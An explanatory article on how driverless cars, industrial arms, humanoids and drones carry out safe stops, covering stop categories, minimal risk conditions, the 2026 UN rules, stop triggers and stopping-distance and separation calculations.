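# Safe-stop behaviour in AI-controlled machines: what it requires and how it is tested in simulation

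## What is a safe stop?

In a safe stop, a driverless car, robot or drone ends a task it cannot or should not continue and reaches a state of acceptably low risk. The way it reaches that state must also be safe, so a car that gets to the hard shoulder by forcing another driver off the road has not made a safe stop. Factory machines have traditionally stopped by losing power, which is still the best method for many of them but works badly for much of what AI now controls.

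If an industrial arm fixed to the floor suddenly loses its main sensor, the camera it uses to locate parts, the control system can cut the power. The brakes in the joints then clamp, stop the arm and hold it in place. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, describes braked, unpowered joints as a very conventional safe state for fixed arms.

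A driverless car could have the same failure at motorway speed, losing its forward lidar, the laser scanner that measures distances ahead. If it also loses power, it rolls to a halt wherever its momentum takes it, probably in a live lane with traffic approaching from behind. To stop safely, it has to keep steering and braking with its remaining sensors until it is out of traffic.

Cutting the power is not a safe stop for a humanoid robot that loses its cameras in mid-stride. The robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so without power it falls, and the average current humanoid weighs 66 kg by Prather and Keller's count. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) use the term "fail-passive gap" for the mismatch between walking robots and the established machinery safety rules, which are based on the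 assumption that a machine without power is harmless. A drone that loses its satellite positioning has the same problem, because only its rotors keep it in the air and cutting the power drops it onto whatever is underneath.

Even a robot arm stops safely only under certain conditions. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, says that electric arms power down faster and more safely than pneumatic or hydraulic ones, and warns that a hydraulic arm can drop on a worker if a line leaks and the pressure falls. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* states that the safety system on the Danish manufacturer's arms does not monitor the gripper at the end of the arm, so an arm can stop correctly and still drop its load.

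### The basic terms

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) proposes defining a *safe state* as one in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. "Unreasonable" implies a threshold below which engineers accept the risk and above which they treat the system as unsafe. The safe state depends on the machine. For the arm, it can be a pose with the power off. A humanoid has to keep balancing, and *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a standing posture with both feet firmly on the ground and both arms raised alongside the body.

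The *emergency stop*, familiar as the red button on a machine, is an older and narrower idea than the safe stop. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2006), defined it, in a since-replaced edition of its standard, as a function that a single human action starts and that averts or reduces hazards to people, the machine or the work in progress. Under the 2015 edition, as the American standards body ANSI explains, the function should be available at all times, and the machine must not run again until someone resets it. Sensors can also stop a factory robot. When a person breaks a beam in a light curtain, a row of beams across an opening, the curtain starts a *protective stop*. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* (2020) treats the emergency stop as an addition to such safeguards, not a substitute for them. An AI-controlled machine on a road or in the air cannot count on anyone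 being near a button, so it often has to supply its own *trigger*, the event or measurement that starts the stop.

For road vehicles, the end state of a safe stop is called the *minimal risk condition* (MRC). BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body's glossary, defines it as a stable, stopped condition to which a driver or an automated driving system brings a vehicle in order to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. Standards differ on how safe that condition has to be. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), in a commentary on the vocabulary of the engineering society SAE, points out that the condition includes what the vehicle does after it stops. BSI's two examples show how much the right response varies. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently to a stop and switch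 on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop immediately where it is.

The movement that takes a vehicle from normal driving to that condition is the *minimal risk manoeuvre*, or MRM. In BSI's *Minimal risk manoeuvre* (2023), an MRM can use two kinds of driving function. Operational functions work over milliseconds, like the small steering inputs that keep a car in its lane. Tactical functions work over seconds, like choosing a lane or judging a gap in traffic. The shuttle needs little beyond braking to halt, but if the car starts from the middle lane, it needs both kinds of function to reach the hard shoulder after the sensor has failed.

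A vehicle should drive only within its *operational design domain*, or ODD: the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its makers designed it. The ODD also limits what they have to prove. A company whose cars drive only on dry motorways need not show that they are safe on icy lanes. This holds only if the cars stay on dry motorways, and *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* presents the MRC as a means of ensuring that they do. If it starts to snow, for example, the car needs an MRC it can reach. The paper also argues for a hierarchy of MRCs, because a car that has lost one sensor has better options than a car that has lost its steering.

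Engineers call the response that leads to the MRC the *fallback*. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, lists two triggers for it: the vehicle has gone outside its ODD, or a failure has affected its ability to drive. The *fallback controller* carries out the stop. It is separate from the controller that performs the task, and usually simpler. When a stop begins in Sun and colleagues' humanoid, the fallback controller takes over the motors from the task controller, keeps the robot balanced, manages its contacts with the ground and brings it to the standing pose.

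### Stop categories

Machinery engineers sort stops into three categories by what happens to the power, following IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. An arm carrying a part along a curve between two fixtures can illustrate the categories.

In a *category 0* stop, the arm loses power immediately. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the joints no longer move in step and the arm can leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. A part held by the arm may then swing into a fixture. In a *category 1* stop, the arm keeps power while it slows down and stays on its path. Once it stands still, the power goes off, and Universal Robots specifies that the brakes then engage. A *category 2* stop also slows the arm under power, but the motors stay on afterwards, and the safety system checks that the arm remains where it stopped.

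Category 0's simplicity is an advantage for the arm because the stop does not depend on the motors or the path-planning software, so it still works when they are at fault. Universal Robots uses it when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the system detects a fault, and a cut wire in the emergency-stop circuit has the same effect. A category 1 stop is more orderly but relies on the controls for a little longer. Manufacturers choose between them according to the reason for stopping. ABB, for example, sets its emergency stop to category 0 by default, and its general and automatic protective stops to category 1.

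The standard generally requires emergency stops to be category 0 or 1, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI-controlled machines. It allows an exception where keeping the power on prevents further hazards and the system monitors the standstill. For a humanoid, that exception is close to the normal case. Ding and colleagues built a work cell in which a light curtain or an emergency-stop button commands a humanoid to stand still and balanced, and they had trouble classifying this stop. It was clearly not category 0, and they tentatively likened it to category 1. However, a robot that needs power to remain standing looks more like category 2 until somebody supports it and switches it off. ISO is drafting a separate standard for industrial robots that balance actively and could become unstable without power.

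### Fail-safe and fail-operational systems

A *fail-safe* system responds to a fault by stopping its function and entering a defined safe condition. The arm with its brakes is the standard example. A *fail-operational* system keeps enough of its function after a fault to finish the manoeuvre. According to Schorn (2021), certain systems in automated cars must keep working after a single failure for long enough to hand control to a human driver or bring the vehicle to a safe state by themselves.

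Engineers use "fail-operational" in more than one sense. Stolte and colleagues reviewed the automotive literature and found that some writers use the term as Schorn does, while others mean that the system carries on as if nothing had happened. Their own definition follows the stricter usage. A system is fail-operational only if it still delivers at least its full normal performance, and one that works safely at less than that is "fail-degraded". The looser sense is the useful one for a safe stop, because a car with weakened steering may be unfit to finish its journey but still able to reach the hard shoulder.

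Their worked example is a steer-by-wire system, which has no mechanical linkage between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Two electric motors, A and B, move the steering rack together. Motor A develops a fault and switches itself to zero torque so that it cannot work against motor B. Motor A has failed safe, but the effect on the steering as a whole depends on motor B. If B alone can supply all the torque the car requires, the steering is fail-operational even in the strict sense. If B can supply less than that, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If there were no motor B, the same shutdown of motor A would leave a moving car without steering.

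A fail-safe part does not make the whole machine fail-safe. A label such as "fail-safe" also holds only for particular faults. Stolte and colleagues note that a single combination of faults the designers have not covered is enough to invalidate a label given to the whole system. For instance, a backup motor offers no protection against a power failure if it shares a supply with the main motor.

### What an AI controller changes

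The discussion so far has assumed that something breaks, and engineers have good methods for that case. A monitor can detect a missing signal, a voltage out of range or a computer that no longer responds, and manufacturers can estimate how often the parts will fail. Ding and colleagues cite a rate of five dangerous failures per billion hours for the control electronics in one Siemens emergency-stop design.

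A learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote, can be wrong even when every part of it works. For example, a pedestrian might cross the road carrying a large sheet of plywood. The camera, cable and processor all work, but the neural network that interprets the image treats the plywood as part of the background. A check for broken parts would find no fault, even though the car should stop.

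Standards for road vehicles recognise the distinction. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) is devoted to hazards that arise from "functional insufficiencies". Some of these insufficiencies are gaps in the specification, as when nobody decided what the car should do at a flooded underpass. Others are shortfalls in performance, as when a detector works as designed but cannot see far enough in fog. ISO states in the introduction that an acceptable level of safety requires dealing with these hazards as well as those due to failures. ISO's document on AI in road vehicles (ISO, 2024) also lists insufficient outputs separately from hardware errors. Prather and Keller make the same point about humanoids, which can lose their balance with no fault anywhere in the system. They argue that a rate of failures per hour describes such behaviour poorly, because the outcome depends on what the robot is doing and what it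 encounters, and that a task success rate describes it better.

The machine therefore needs triggers that respond to bad decisions and unfamiliar conditions as well as to failed components. It also needs a way to stop that does not depend on the controller whose decisions are in doubt, which is the main argument for a separate fallback controller. However, balancing a humanoid is hard enough that the fallback controller may itself be learned, and Sun and colleagues assume that theirs is well trained.

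### What a simulator computes

A simulator is a program that predicts how a machine will move. It stores the state of the machine and its surroundings as numbers (positions, speeds, joint angles, points of contact) and calculates the state a fraction of a second later. Sun and colleagues write this step as xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ), where xₜ is the current state, uₜ is the command to the motors, wₜ represents disturbances and errors in the model, and f is the rule, mostly physics, that gives the next state. The program repeats this step many times to produce a complete movement. To test a stop, the engineer starts the simulated robot in some state, such as halfway through a stride with a box in its hands, gives control to the fallback controller, and runs the simulation until the robot is standing, it has fallen, or the time limit is reached.

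Engineers test stops in simulation first because they most need to see failures, and a failure on hardware can wreck an expensive robot or injure someone. Failures are also rare. A competent robot spends nearly all its time in states from which it can stop without trouble, so a team that only watched it work would wait a long time for an informative case. Hardware tests are also hard to repeat, because nobody can place a real robot in mid-stride; it has to walk there, and it arrives slightly differently each time. A simulator can load exactly the same state a thousand times and change only the friction of the floor. The simulator's weak point is f, which only approximates real friction, motors and delays. Sun and colleagues limit the error by starting their simulated stops from states they recorded on the physical robot, so the simulator has to predict only the stop itself.

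## What makes a stopped machine safe?

A machine that has stopped can still roll away, drop its load or block an ambulance. Engineers therefore need to know what a safe stopped state requires, and the rules for road vehicles cover only some of these requirements.

### What the end state must provide

A stopped machine has to stay still, and it should do so without power. A car that holds itself on a slope with pressure from an electric pump will roll when the battery runs down. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) recommends that whatever keeps a stopped car stationary should not depend on the car having power. A parking brake that clamps mechanically meets that condition, and so do the joint brakes of an industrial arm. A humanoid that needs power to stay standing does not, so a person has to support it before its battery runs down or its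 balance controller fails.

Any load must also stay in place. An arm's gripper needs its own way to hold the load, because the arm's safety system may not monitor the gripper. One solution is a spring that keeps the jaws shut if the current or air pressure fails.

The machine must also stop somewhere that does not create a new hazard. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual argument for stopping, that less motion means fewer collisions, depends on surrounding traffic being able to adapt to a stationary vehicle. Traffic may not be able to adapt if the vehicle has stopped just past a blind bend. The paper's survey of incidents includes driverless cars that partly blocked traffic after stopping because of severe weather, one of them on a ramp.

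Other people have to see a stopped machine in time to avoid it. A car normally uses hazard lights for this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, lists lighting and signalling among the parts of the driving task. If one computer drives the car and controls the lights, its failure can leave the car stopped in the road without lights.

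Rescuers need to be able to reach the people inside a stopped vehicle and to get past it. Stopping on the hard shoulder can make both difficult. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of the standard ISO 23793, defines the shoulder as both a refuge for vehicles with a problem and a way for emergency vehicles to bypass congestion. A car that stops there in a traffic jam may therefore block an ambulance. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, add that the shoulder may not have enough room if several vehicles of a fleet stop on it.

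### The risk of getting there

A machine can also cause harm while it is stopping. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) covers a driverless vehicle that works on the hard shoulder. Its fallback mode, "safe halt", ran without any perception of the surroundings. The analysts found that if this mode took over and failed to stop the vehicle, it could drift at 0.4 metres per second into the neighbouring lane, where a convoy of trucks might be passing, or hit a car that had made an emergency stop on the shoulder. They estimated that an obstacle appeared on the shoulder about once a week, so the second case was realistic.

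For this reason, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) reserves the name "minimal risk manoeuvre" for a manoeuvre that takes the surroundings into account. A stop that ignores them may end in a minimal risk condition by chance, but so may any other movement. ISO similarly says the manoeuvre should aim to stop in the "safest achievable way" rather than as quickly as possible, while the car's ordinary collision avoidance keeps running. Hard braking is therefore not the default, because although it shortens the stopping distance, the driver behind may not be able to brake as hard.

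The two kinds of risk add up, and a simple sum shows how they trade against each other:

R = R_path + r × T

Here R_path is the risk of the manoeuvre, r is the risk per minute of standing where the car stops, and T is the number of minutes it stays there. A longer drive to a better place is worthwhile only if it lowers r × T by more than it raises R_path.

The risk of a stop depends on how long it lasts as well as where the car stands. Suppose, for illustration, that a minute in a live lane is as dangerous as 20 minutes on the shoulder. Five minutes in the lane are then as dangerous as 100 minutes on the shoulder, so a car that waits three hours on the shoulder for a tow truck runs more risk than one that leaves the lane after five minutes. Kröger and Brettin argue that a shoulder stop should end as soon as possible, because it may not stay safe as the traffic changes.

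### What the definitions require

The term "minimal risk condition" comes from J3016, SAE's vocabulary. The 2018 edition defined it much as BSI does, but without the words "stable" and "stopped". The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium noted that it gave no criterion for deciding whether a condition is good enough in a given situation. The 2021 wording, which ISO adopts, adds both words. This rules out a car that is still creeping along, but it doesn't set a level of risk.

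The EU definition is nearly the same and also requires only a reduced risk of a crash. However, the European Commission defines the manoeuvre as one that stops the vehicle "in a safe condition", and then defines that phrase as minimal risk conditions. The definition therefore equates reduced risk with safety, which critics of the term dispute.

The regulation does set a threshold. It defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk, for occupants and other road users, than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. This is a sensible benchmark, since manually driven cars also break down in live lanes. But it applies to the overall risk of the service, so a fleet could meet it while making some very poor stops. The regulation also lets an operator correct a poor stop by asking the stationary vehicle to move itself to a "nearby preferable location" at no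 more than 6 km/h, so moving 100 metres takes at least a minute. The regulation has changed since 2022, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

ISO says more about the movement than about the end state. Its standard for light vehicles sorts manoeuvres by where the car ends up and how much control it needs to get there:

- In a *straight stop* (type 1), the car brakes and stays stable but makes no attempt to follow a curving lane.
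- In an *in-lane stop* (type 2), it also steers, so that it comes to rest within its lane.
- In a *road-shoulder stop*, it leaves the traffic lane altogether, which means finding a free stretch of shoulder and moving across to it.

The car should choose the type that best reduces the risk, given its own condition and the traffic. The standard also has rules for changing type partway through. The 2024 document sets performance requirements and tests only for the two simpler types. The shoulder stop usually leads to the best place on a motorway, but its requirements are in a second part that was still a draft when Kröger and Brettin wrote in August 2026. ISO accepts that a car may break traffic rules to reduce the risk, for instance by stopping in its lane.

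If the automated driving system is too badly damaged to control the vehicle, a simpler vehicle function stops the car in its path. ISO, like SAE, calls this a *failure mitigation strategy* and does not count it as a minimal risk manoeuvre. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium gives two examples that show how fine the distinction is. If several redundant sensors contradict one another and the system orders a stop in the lane, the car reaches a minimal risk condition. If a swarm of insects blinds several sensors at once and incapacitates the system, the car may stop in the same lane, but that stop counts as failure mitigation, even though the car is the same obstacle to the driver behind.

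### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted the newest rules, which are global. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls them the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The rules are split into two texts because they fall under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States.

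Neither text took effect when the forum adopted it. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. The process for the GTR is slower. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each signatory is expected to start bringing all or part of the GTR into national law, but a country that decides it cannot may decline and explain why.

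Both texts keep the initials MRC but now call the stopped state a *mitigated risk condition* rather than a minimal risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* records that the drafters also proposed replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one of the GTR's tables with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is a weaker claim than "minimal", because it means only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been, not that it is the lowest available. The new term is arguably more honest, but it makes the question of what risk is acceptable harder to avoid.

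The rules mostly pass that question to the manufacturer. At a session in March 2026, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the regulations rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on three other things: the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in service, and its *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. The safety case has to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and the choice of stopping places is naturally part of that argument. (The rules also cover the simulators that supply some of the evidence.)

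Draft guidance on the two regulations, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, is more concrete about end states. The regulations' performance requirements determine when a vehicle must reach the condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is. The drafters expect the vehicle to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and perhaps its hazard lights. The possible end states they list are a stop in the lane, a stop on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking spot. The same rules can therefore accept a car stopped in a live lane or in a parking bay, if the circumstances justify it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the working party on automated vehicles sent the guidance to WP.29 for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption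 in March 2027.

Two comments that SAE submitted on 26 April 2026 show why it matters that "safe" is undefined. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE interprets the rules as requiring a vehicle that leaves its operational design domain to aim for a stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. In *ADS* (2026), it points out that manufacturers must report failures to reach the condition but need not report a vehicle that reaches it in an unsafe place, which the regulation does not define. They also need not report conflicts with other road users if the vehicle still reaches the condition.

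SAE made these comments before the June vote, and late amendments changed some of the fallback requirements. If SAE's reading holds for the final text, a manufacturer must aim for its cars to stop in a safe place but need not report when they don't, unless something else about the stop makes it reportable. A fleet could then have a perfect record of reaching the condition even if its cars regularly stopped in live lanes. Regulators would need another source of data to find out how often that happened.

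### Does any stable stop count as success?

The definitions allow every stable stop to count as a success, and there is a practical reason to be generous. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium prefers that a car park outside the active lanes, but insists that a stop in its own path must also count as valid where it is the best or the only option. Its examples include a broken axle, a flooded road with no usable shoulder, and slow traffic so dense that a car on reserve power would run out before reaching the roadside. Rejecting such a stop would not make a better one possible, and might lead a designer to make the car keep driving towards the shoulder with a broken axle.

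The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, accepts all this but still thinks the definition is faulty. Under SAE's scheme, a level 3 system can rely on a human to take over when it cannot continue, while a level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. If that condition is whatever state the system can manage at the time, every system that reliably stops has reached it. A car designed only to brake in its lane would qualify as level 4, and level 3 would disappear as a separate category.

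He solves this by splitting the concept in two. The *attainable* condition is the best the car can do given everything that has gone wrong, including faults in its own driving system. The *expected* condition is the best the car could do, given the state of the road and the rest of the vehicle, if its driving system had no faults or design limits. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, a stop in the lane may be both attainable and expected, because no driving system could do better. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, a stop in the lane may be all the car can attain, but the expected condition is still the shoulder, because the car could get there with working sensors. The car should still stop in the lane, but that stop counts as a failure of the driving system, though not necessarily a blameworthy one.

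Smith's scheme requires distinguishing the driving system from the rest of the vehicle, which he admits is hard. But his objection to the circular definition seems right. A test that every stopping car passes cannot distinguish a well-designed fallback from a poor one, and it gives manufacturers no reason to fit the second set of sensors that would have got the car to the shoulder.

He also proposes a ranking of stopping places that runs from stopping on the spot, through an active traffic lane, a narrow shoulder, a wide shoulder and a car park, to the front of a hospital emergency department. A hospital is relevant because the passenger is sometimes the reason for stopping. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Gyllenhammar and colleagues, also calls for a hierarchy. In Kröger and Brettin's summary, Gyllenhammar's group judges whether a condition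 is acceptable by how often the car has to make such manoeuvres, how risky the position is, and how quickly someone resolves the situation. The last two correspond to r and T in the sum above, and the frequency multiplies the whole sum, so a stop in a live lane may be tolerable once in a car's lifetime but not once a week.

Kröger and Brettin draw the most demanding conclusion. To them, the minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available in the situation, and it may still be too risky to accept. If no operator could improve matters afterwards, they suggest that the car should perhaps not have been driving there, even if it can handle the road well when nothing goes wrong. On this view, a long tunnel without a shoulder could lie outside a car's operational design domain just because it has no good place to stop. Excluding such roads would make driverless services less useful,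 and it may be too strict for roads where society already tolerates breakdowns of human-driven cars. But it would place the decision at the design stage, when there is time to think about it.

### Ranking three stopping places

A fixed list cannot settle every case, because the same place can be a good choice for one fault and a bad one for another. In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) in the motorway lane next to the hard shoulder. The next exit is 2 km ahead, and its ramp leads down to a junction with traffic lights.

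Suppose first that the car has a minor fault: one of its rear radars has failed, and other sensors cover most of the same area. Stopping in the lane is the worst choice. A driver approaching at 30 metres per second who notices the stationary car from 100 metres away has just over three seconds to react. The shoulder is much better, and the exit may be better still, because the car can then park away from fast traffic. Reaching the exit would take 90 seconds at a cautious 80 km/h. The ranking is therefore exit, shoulder, lane, provided that the fault is minor. If the dead radar is the first sign of a failing power supply, other systems could fail within those 90 seconds, and the shoulder becomes the best choice. Kröger and Brettin regard the shoulder as usually the least risky place to stop on a highway, and consider driving on to an exit mainly when the shoulder is not safe enough.

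Suppose the car is losing its brakes and can slow down by only 1.5 metres per second every second. It needs 20 seconds and 300 metres to stop, even if it stays in its lane. If its steering and sensors work and the shoulder is clear, it can move over while it slows down, so reaching the safer place adds little risk. The exit was the best choice for the first car but is the worst for this one, because it keeps the car moving for more than a minute while the brakes deteriorate, then sends it downhill to a junction where it has to stop. The ranking becomes shoulder, lane, exit. A broken-down van on the shoulder within those 300 metres would put the lane first. Wherever the car stops, a parking brake that does not depend on the failing system has to hold it there.

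If the vehicle does stop in the lane, the two sides of the dispute would record the stop differently. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium accepts an actuator that no longer carries out its commands as a reason for a valid stop in the path. Smith's answer would depend on which side of his line the brakes fall, and he uses a brake actuator to show how hard that line is to draw.

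## When should a machine stop, and when may it move again?

The car with failing brakes has an obvious reason to stop. Other reasons are harder to recognise, and the standards for road vehicles do little to list them. BSI gives four examples: a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, departure from the operational design domain, and a human driver who does not respond to a request to take over. *Classification of Minimal Risk Maneuver for Automated Driving* (Yoshino, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2022) starts from two cases, the unresponsive driver and a level 4 vehicle that is about to leave its domain. ISO 23793-1 covers a manoeuvre from its start to its end. ISO deliberately left out how the car detects a failure or decides to begin the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes.

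Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for a car to stop and sort them into three groups. The first contains problems that arise while the car is inside its domain, such as a collision, a software error, a lost radio connection or flash ice. The second covers the limits of the domain itself. These two groups follow the existing literature, including ISO 23793-1. Kröger and Brettin added the third for events that the designers did not expect or did not take into account. It includes hazards that the designers foresaw but underestimated, changed conditions that no software update has covered, and passengers who behave wrongly.

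Passengers did not fit the older scheme. Someone who tries to open a door at speed has not broken the car or taken it outside its domain, but the car may still have to stop. Even complete descriptions of the faults and the domain would therefore leave out some reasons for stopping. But the newer list gives no frequencies, and its groups overlap, since violent interference by a passenger is in the first group and other misbehaviour is in the last. No sensor can directly detect that an event was "unconsidered by design", so a car can react to such an event only through a side effect it measures, such as an unexplained jolt or a passenger's request to stop.

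### What triggers measure and what they miss

Sorting the reasons for stopping by what a machine can measure is more useful for designing triggers. Most fall into six classes.

*Component faults* are the best understood. Monitors check for dead computers and abnormal voltages, and compare sensors that ought to agree. The European Commission requires a driverless car to diagnose its own faults and assess whether it can still perform the whole driving task. A minimal risk manoeuvre is required only when it cannot. These checks miss parts that work correctly but produce a wrong answer, like the camera and network that failed to detect the plywood. They can also miss a fault that affects two supposedly independent parts in the same way. For example, a low sun may blind two identical cameras while their outputs still agree. Kröger and Brettin therefore recommend backups of a different design,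 and cite the nuclear industry, where adding more identical emergency generators did not make a total failure rare enough.

A car detects that it is *leaving the operational design domain* by comparing current conditions with a list. The European Commission's list includes rain and snow, the time of day, light, fog, lane markings, the type of road and, where it applies, the geographical area. The car must also anticipate an exit, because if it notices heavy snow only when driving through it, it has already left its domain. This trigger misses conditions that nobody put on the list, and some that the sensors measure only indirectly. A rain sensor, for example, measures water on the windscreen, but the danger comes from reduced tyre grip.

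*Lost communication* is simple to detect. The machine expects a message at fixed intervals and starts a timer after each one. If the timer runs out, the link has failed. Kröger and Brettin list long interruptions separately from short ones that exceed what the design permits, including those in dead spots. The timer does not catch a link that still works but delivers old or false data, which is what a competent attacker would aim for. The urgency of a lost link depends on the machine. A self-driving car can usually continue for a while without a connection, although it can't call for help, but a remotely steered machine has no driver once the link is lost.

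To detect *a person too close*, the machine measures distance with light curtains, laser scanners, radar or cameras. A scanner mounted horizontally near the floor detects legs but not an arm reaching over its field, and no optical sensor detects a person behind a stack of boxes. The safe distance is also calculated from an assumed top speed for the person, so it is too short if someone runs or falls towards the robot faster than that.

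*A human stop command* draws on judgement that the machine lacks, so it can catch problems in any of the other classes. The European Commission requires driverless cars to give passengers a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, and lets an operator in the car or at a remote site request one too. A person's failure to act can also trigger the manoeuvre. China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 requires a level 3 system to carry it out if the person who should take over does not. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. The weakness of this class is that people have to notice the problem first. A sleeping passenger will not, and one who needs two seconds to find the button will have travelled 30 metres by then at city speeds. People also press things by accident, and Kröger and Brettin want cars to resist unintended contact with the driver's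 controls.

The last class is *the controller's own uncertainty*. A neural network can output a low confidence score for what it has recognised. Engineers can also run several networks on the same image and measure how much their outputs differ, or measure how much the image differs from the training data. These signals are the only automatic way to detect many of the events in Kröger and Brettin's added group. (Monitors trained to predict whether a stop would still succeed serve a different purpose.) The signals miss confident mistakes, which are the worst failures for safety. If all the networks were trained on the same images, they may all classify the plywood as background, and comparing their outputs would not reveal the mistake.

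One class of trigger can sometimes catch what another misses. If the perception system is confident but wrong, a separate radar may still detect a person too close, or a passenger may shout. But Kröger and Brettin found gaps even for ordinary technical faults. In two brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts, they used a tree of yes-or-no questions to trace what could follow from five of the reasons on their list. In most cases the car could start the manoeuvre safely and come to rest. In some, it would have kept driving under conditions that broke traffic rules or went beyond its design, so they asked whether somebody should monitor such cars continuously from outside. A small group's thought experiment cannot show how often that would happen, but it does show that experts can find missing triggers before any car is on the road.

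### How early a trigger must fire

A trigger that detects the right event too late is useless. The distance a vehicle needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the time between the event and the start of braking, and a is the deceleration. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) with a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s² covers 7.5 metres before the brakes act and 28.1 metres while they do, 35.6 metres in all. The braking figure is realistic for a planned stop, since the European Commission asks driverless cars to aim for no more than 4 m/s² during a minimal risk manoeuvre unless the failure is severe.

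Speed matters most because it is squared. At 30 metres per second, the same vehicle needs 127.5 metres to stop, more than three and a half times as far. Grip matters nearly as much. On ice that allows braking at only 1 m/s², the vehicle needs 120 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, so the trigger for ice has to fire much earlier than the trigger for a blocked road. Detection time is also part of t, so if the monitor takes an extra second to confirm a fault at that speed, the vehicle travels another 15 metres.

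The formula also gives the highest speed at which the car can stop within its sensor range. Suppose fog reduces that range to 30 metres. At 15 metres per second, the car can no longer stop in time for a stationary object that appears at the edge of the range, but it can if it slows to 13.6 metres per second, about 49 km/h.

Near a robot arm, both parties move. The arm needs time to stop, and the person may keep walking towards it in the meantime. The method for calculating how far apart they must be comes from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. As Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain, ISO has now absorbed that specification into ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for installing industrial robots, and its methods have changed from recommendations into requirements. The protective separation distance is a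 sum:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person can walk from the moment the sensor detects them until the arm stands still.
- S_r is how far the arm moves before it starts to brake.
- S_s is how far it moves while braking.
- C, the intrusion distance, allows for how far a hand or other body part can reach into the field before the sensor registers it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the measured position of the person.
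- Z_r is the uncertainty in the position of the robot.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for a small arm, the UR5. The person approaches at 0.8 metres per second and the arm at 0.3. The controller reacts in 0.08 seconds and the arm takes another 0.15 seconds to stop. S_h is therefore 0.8 × 0.23, or 18.4 cm, and S_r is 2.4 cm. If the arm slows evenly, S_s is about 2.3 cm. The intrusion distance is 8 cm and each uncertainty is 2 cm, so the total is about 35 cm.

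More than half of that distance comes from the person's movement, and the walking speed is an assumption. The paper uses 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small. At 1.6 metres per second, a common figure for a walking adult, the same arm needs about 53 cm. The times must also be accurate, and Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 standard requires the installer to state the robot's response times and stopping distances in the handbook.

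The sum gives a distance for a known speed. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the conventional formula for the reverse problem, the highest speed at which the arm may approach a person who is a distance d₀ away:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T)² + 2a(d₀ − C)) − a·T − v_h

Here v_h is the person's speed, a is the arm's deceleration, T is its reaction time and C is the smallest gap allowed. With their settings (1.6 m/s, 2.5 m/s², 0.15 s and 0.25 m), the arm may move at 1.4 m/s when the person is 2 m away and at about 0.56 m/s when the person is 1 m away, and it must have stopped by the time the person is 0.49 m away.

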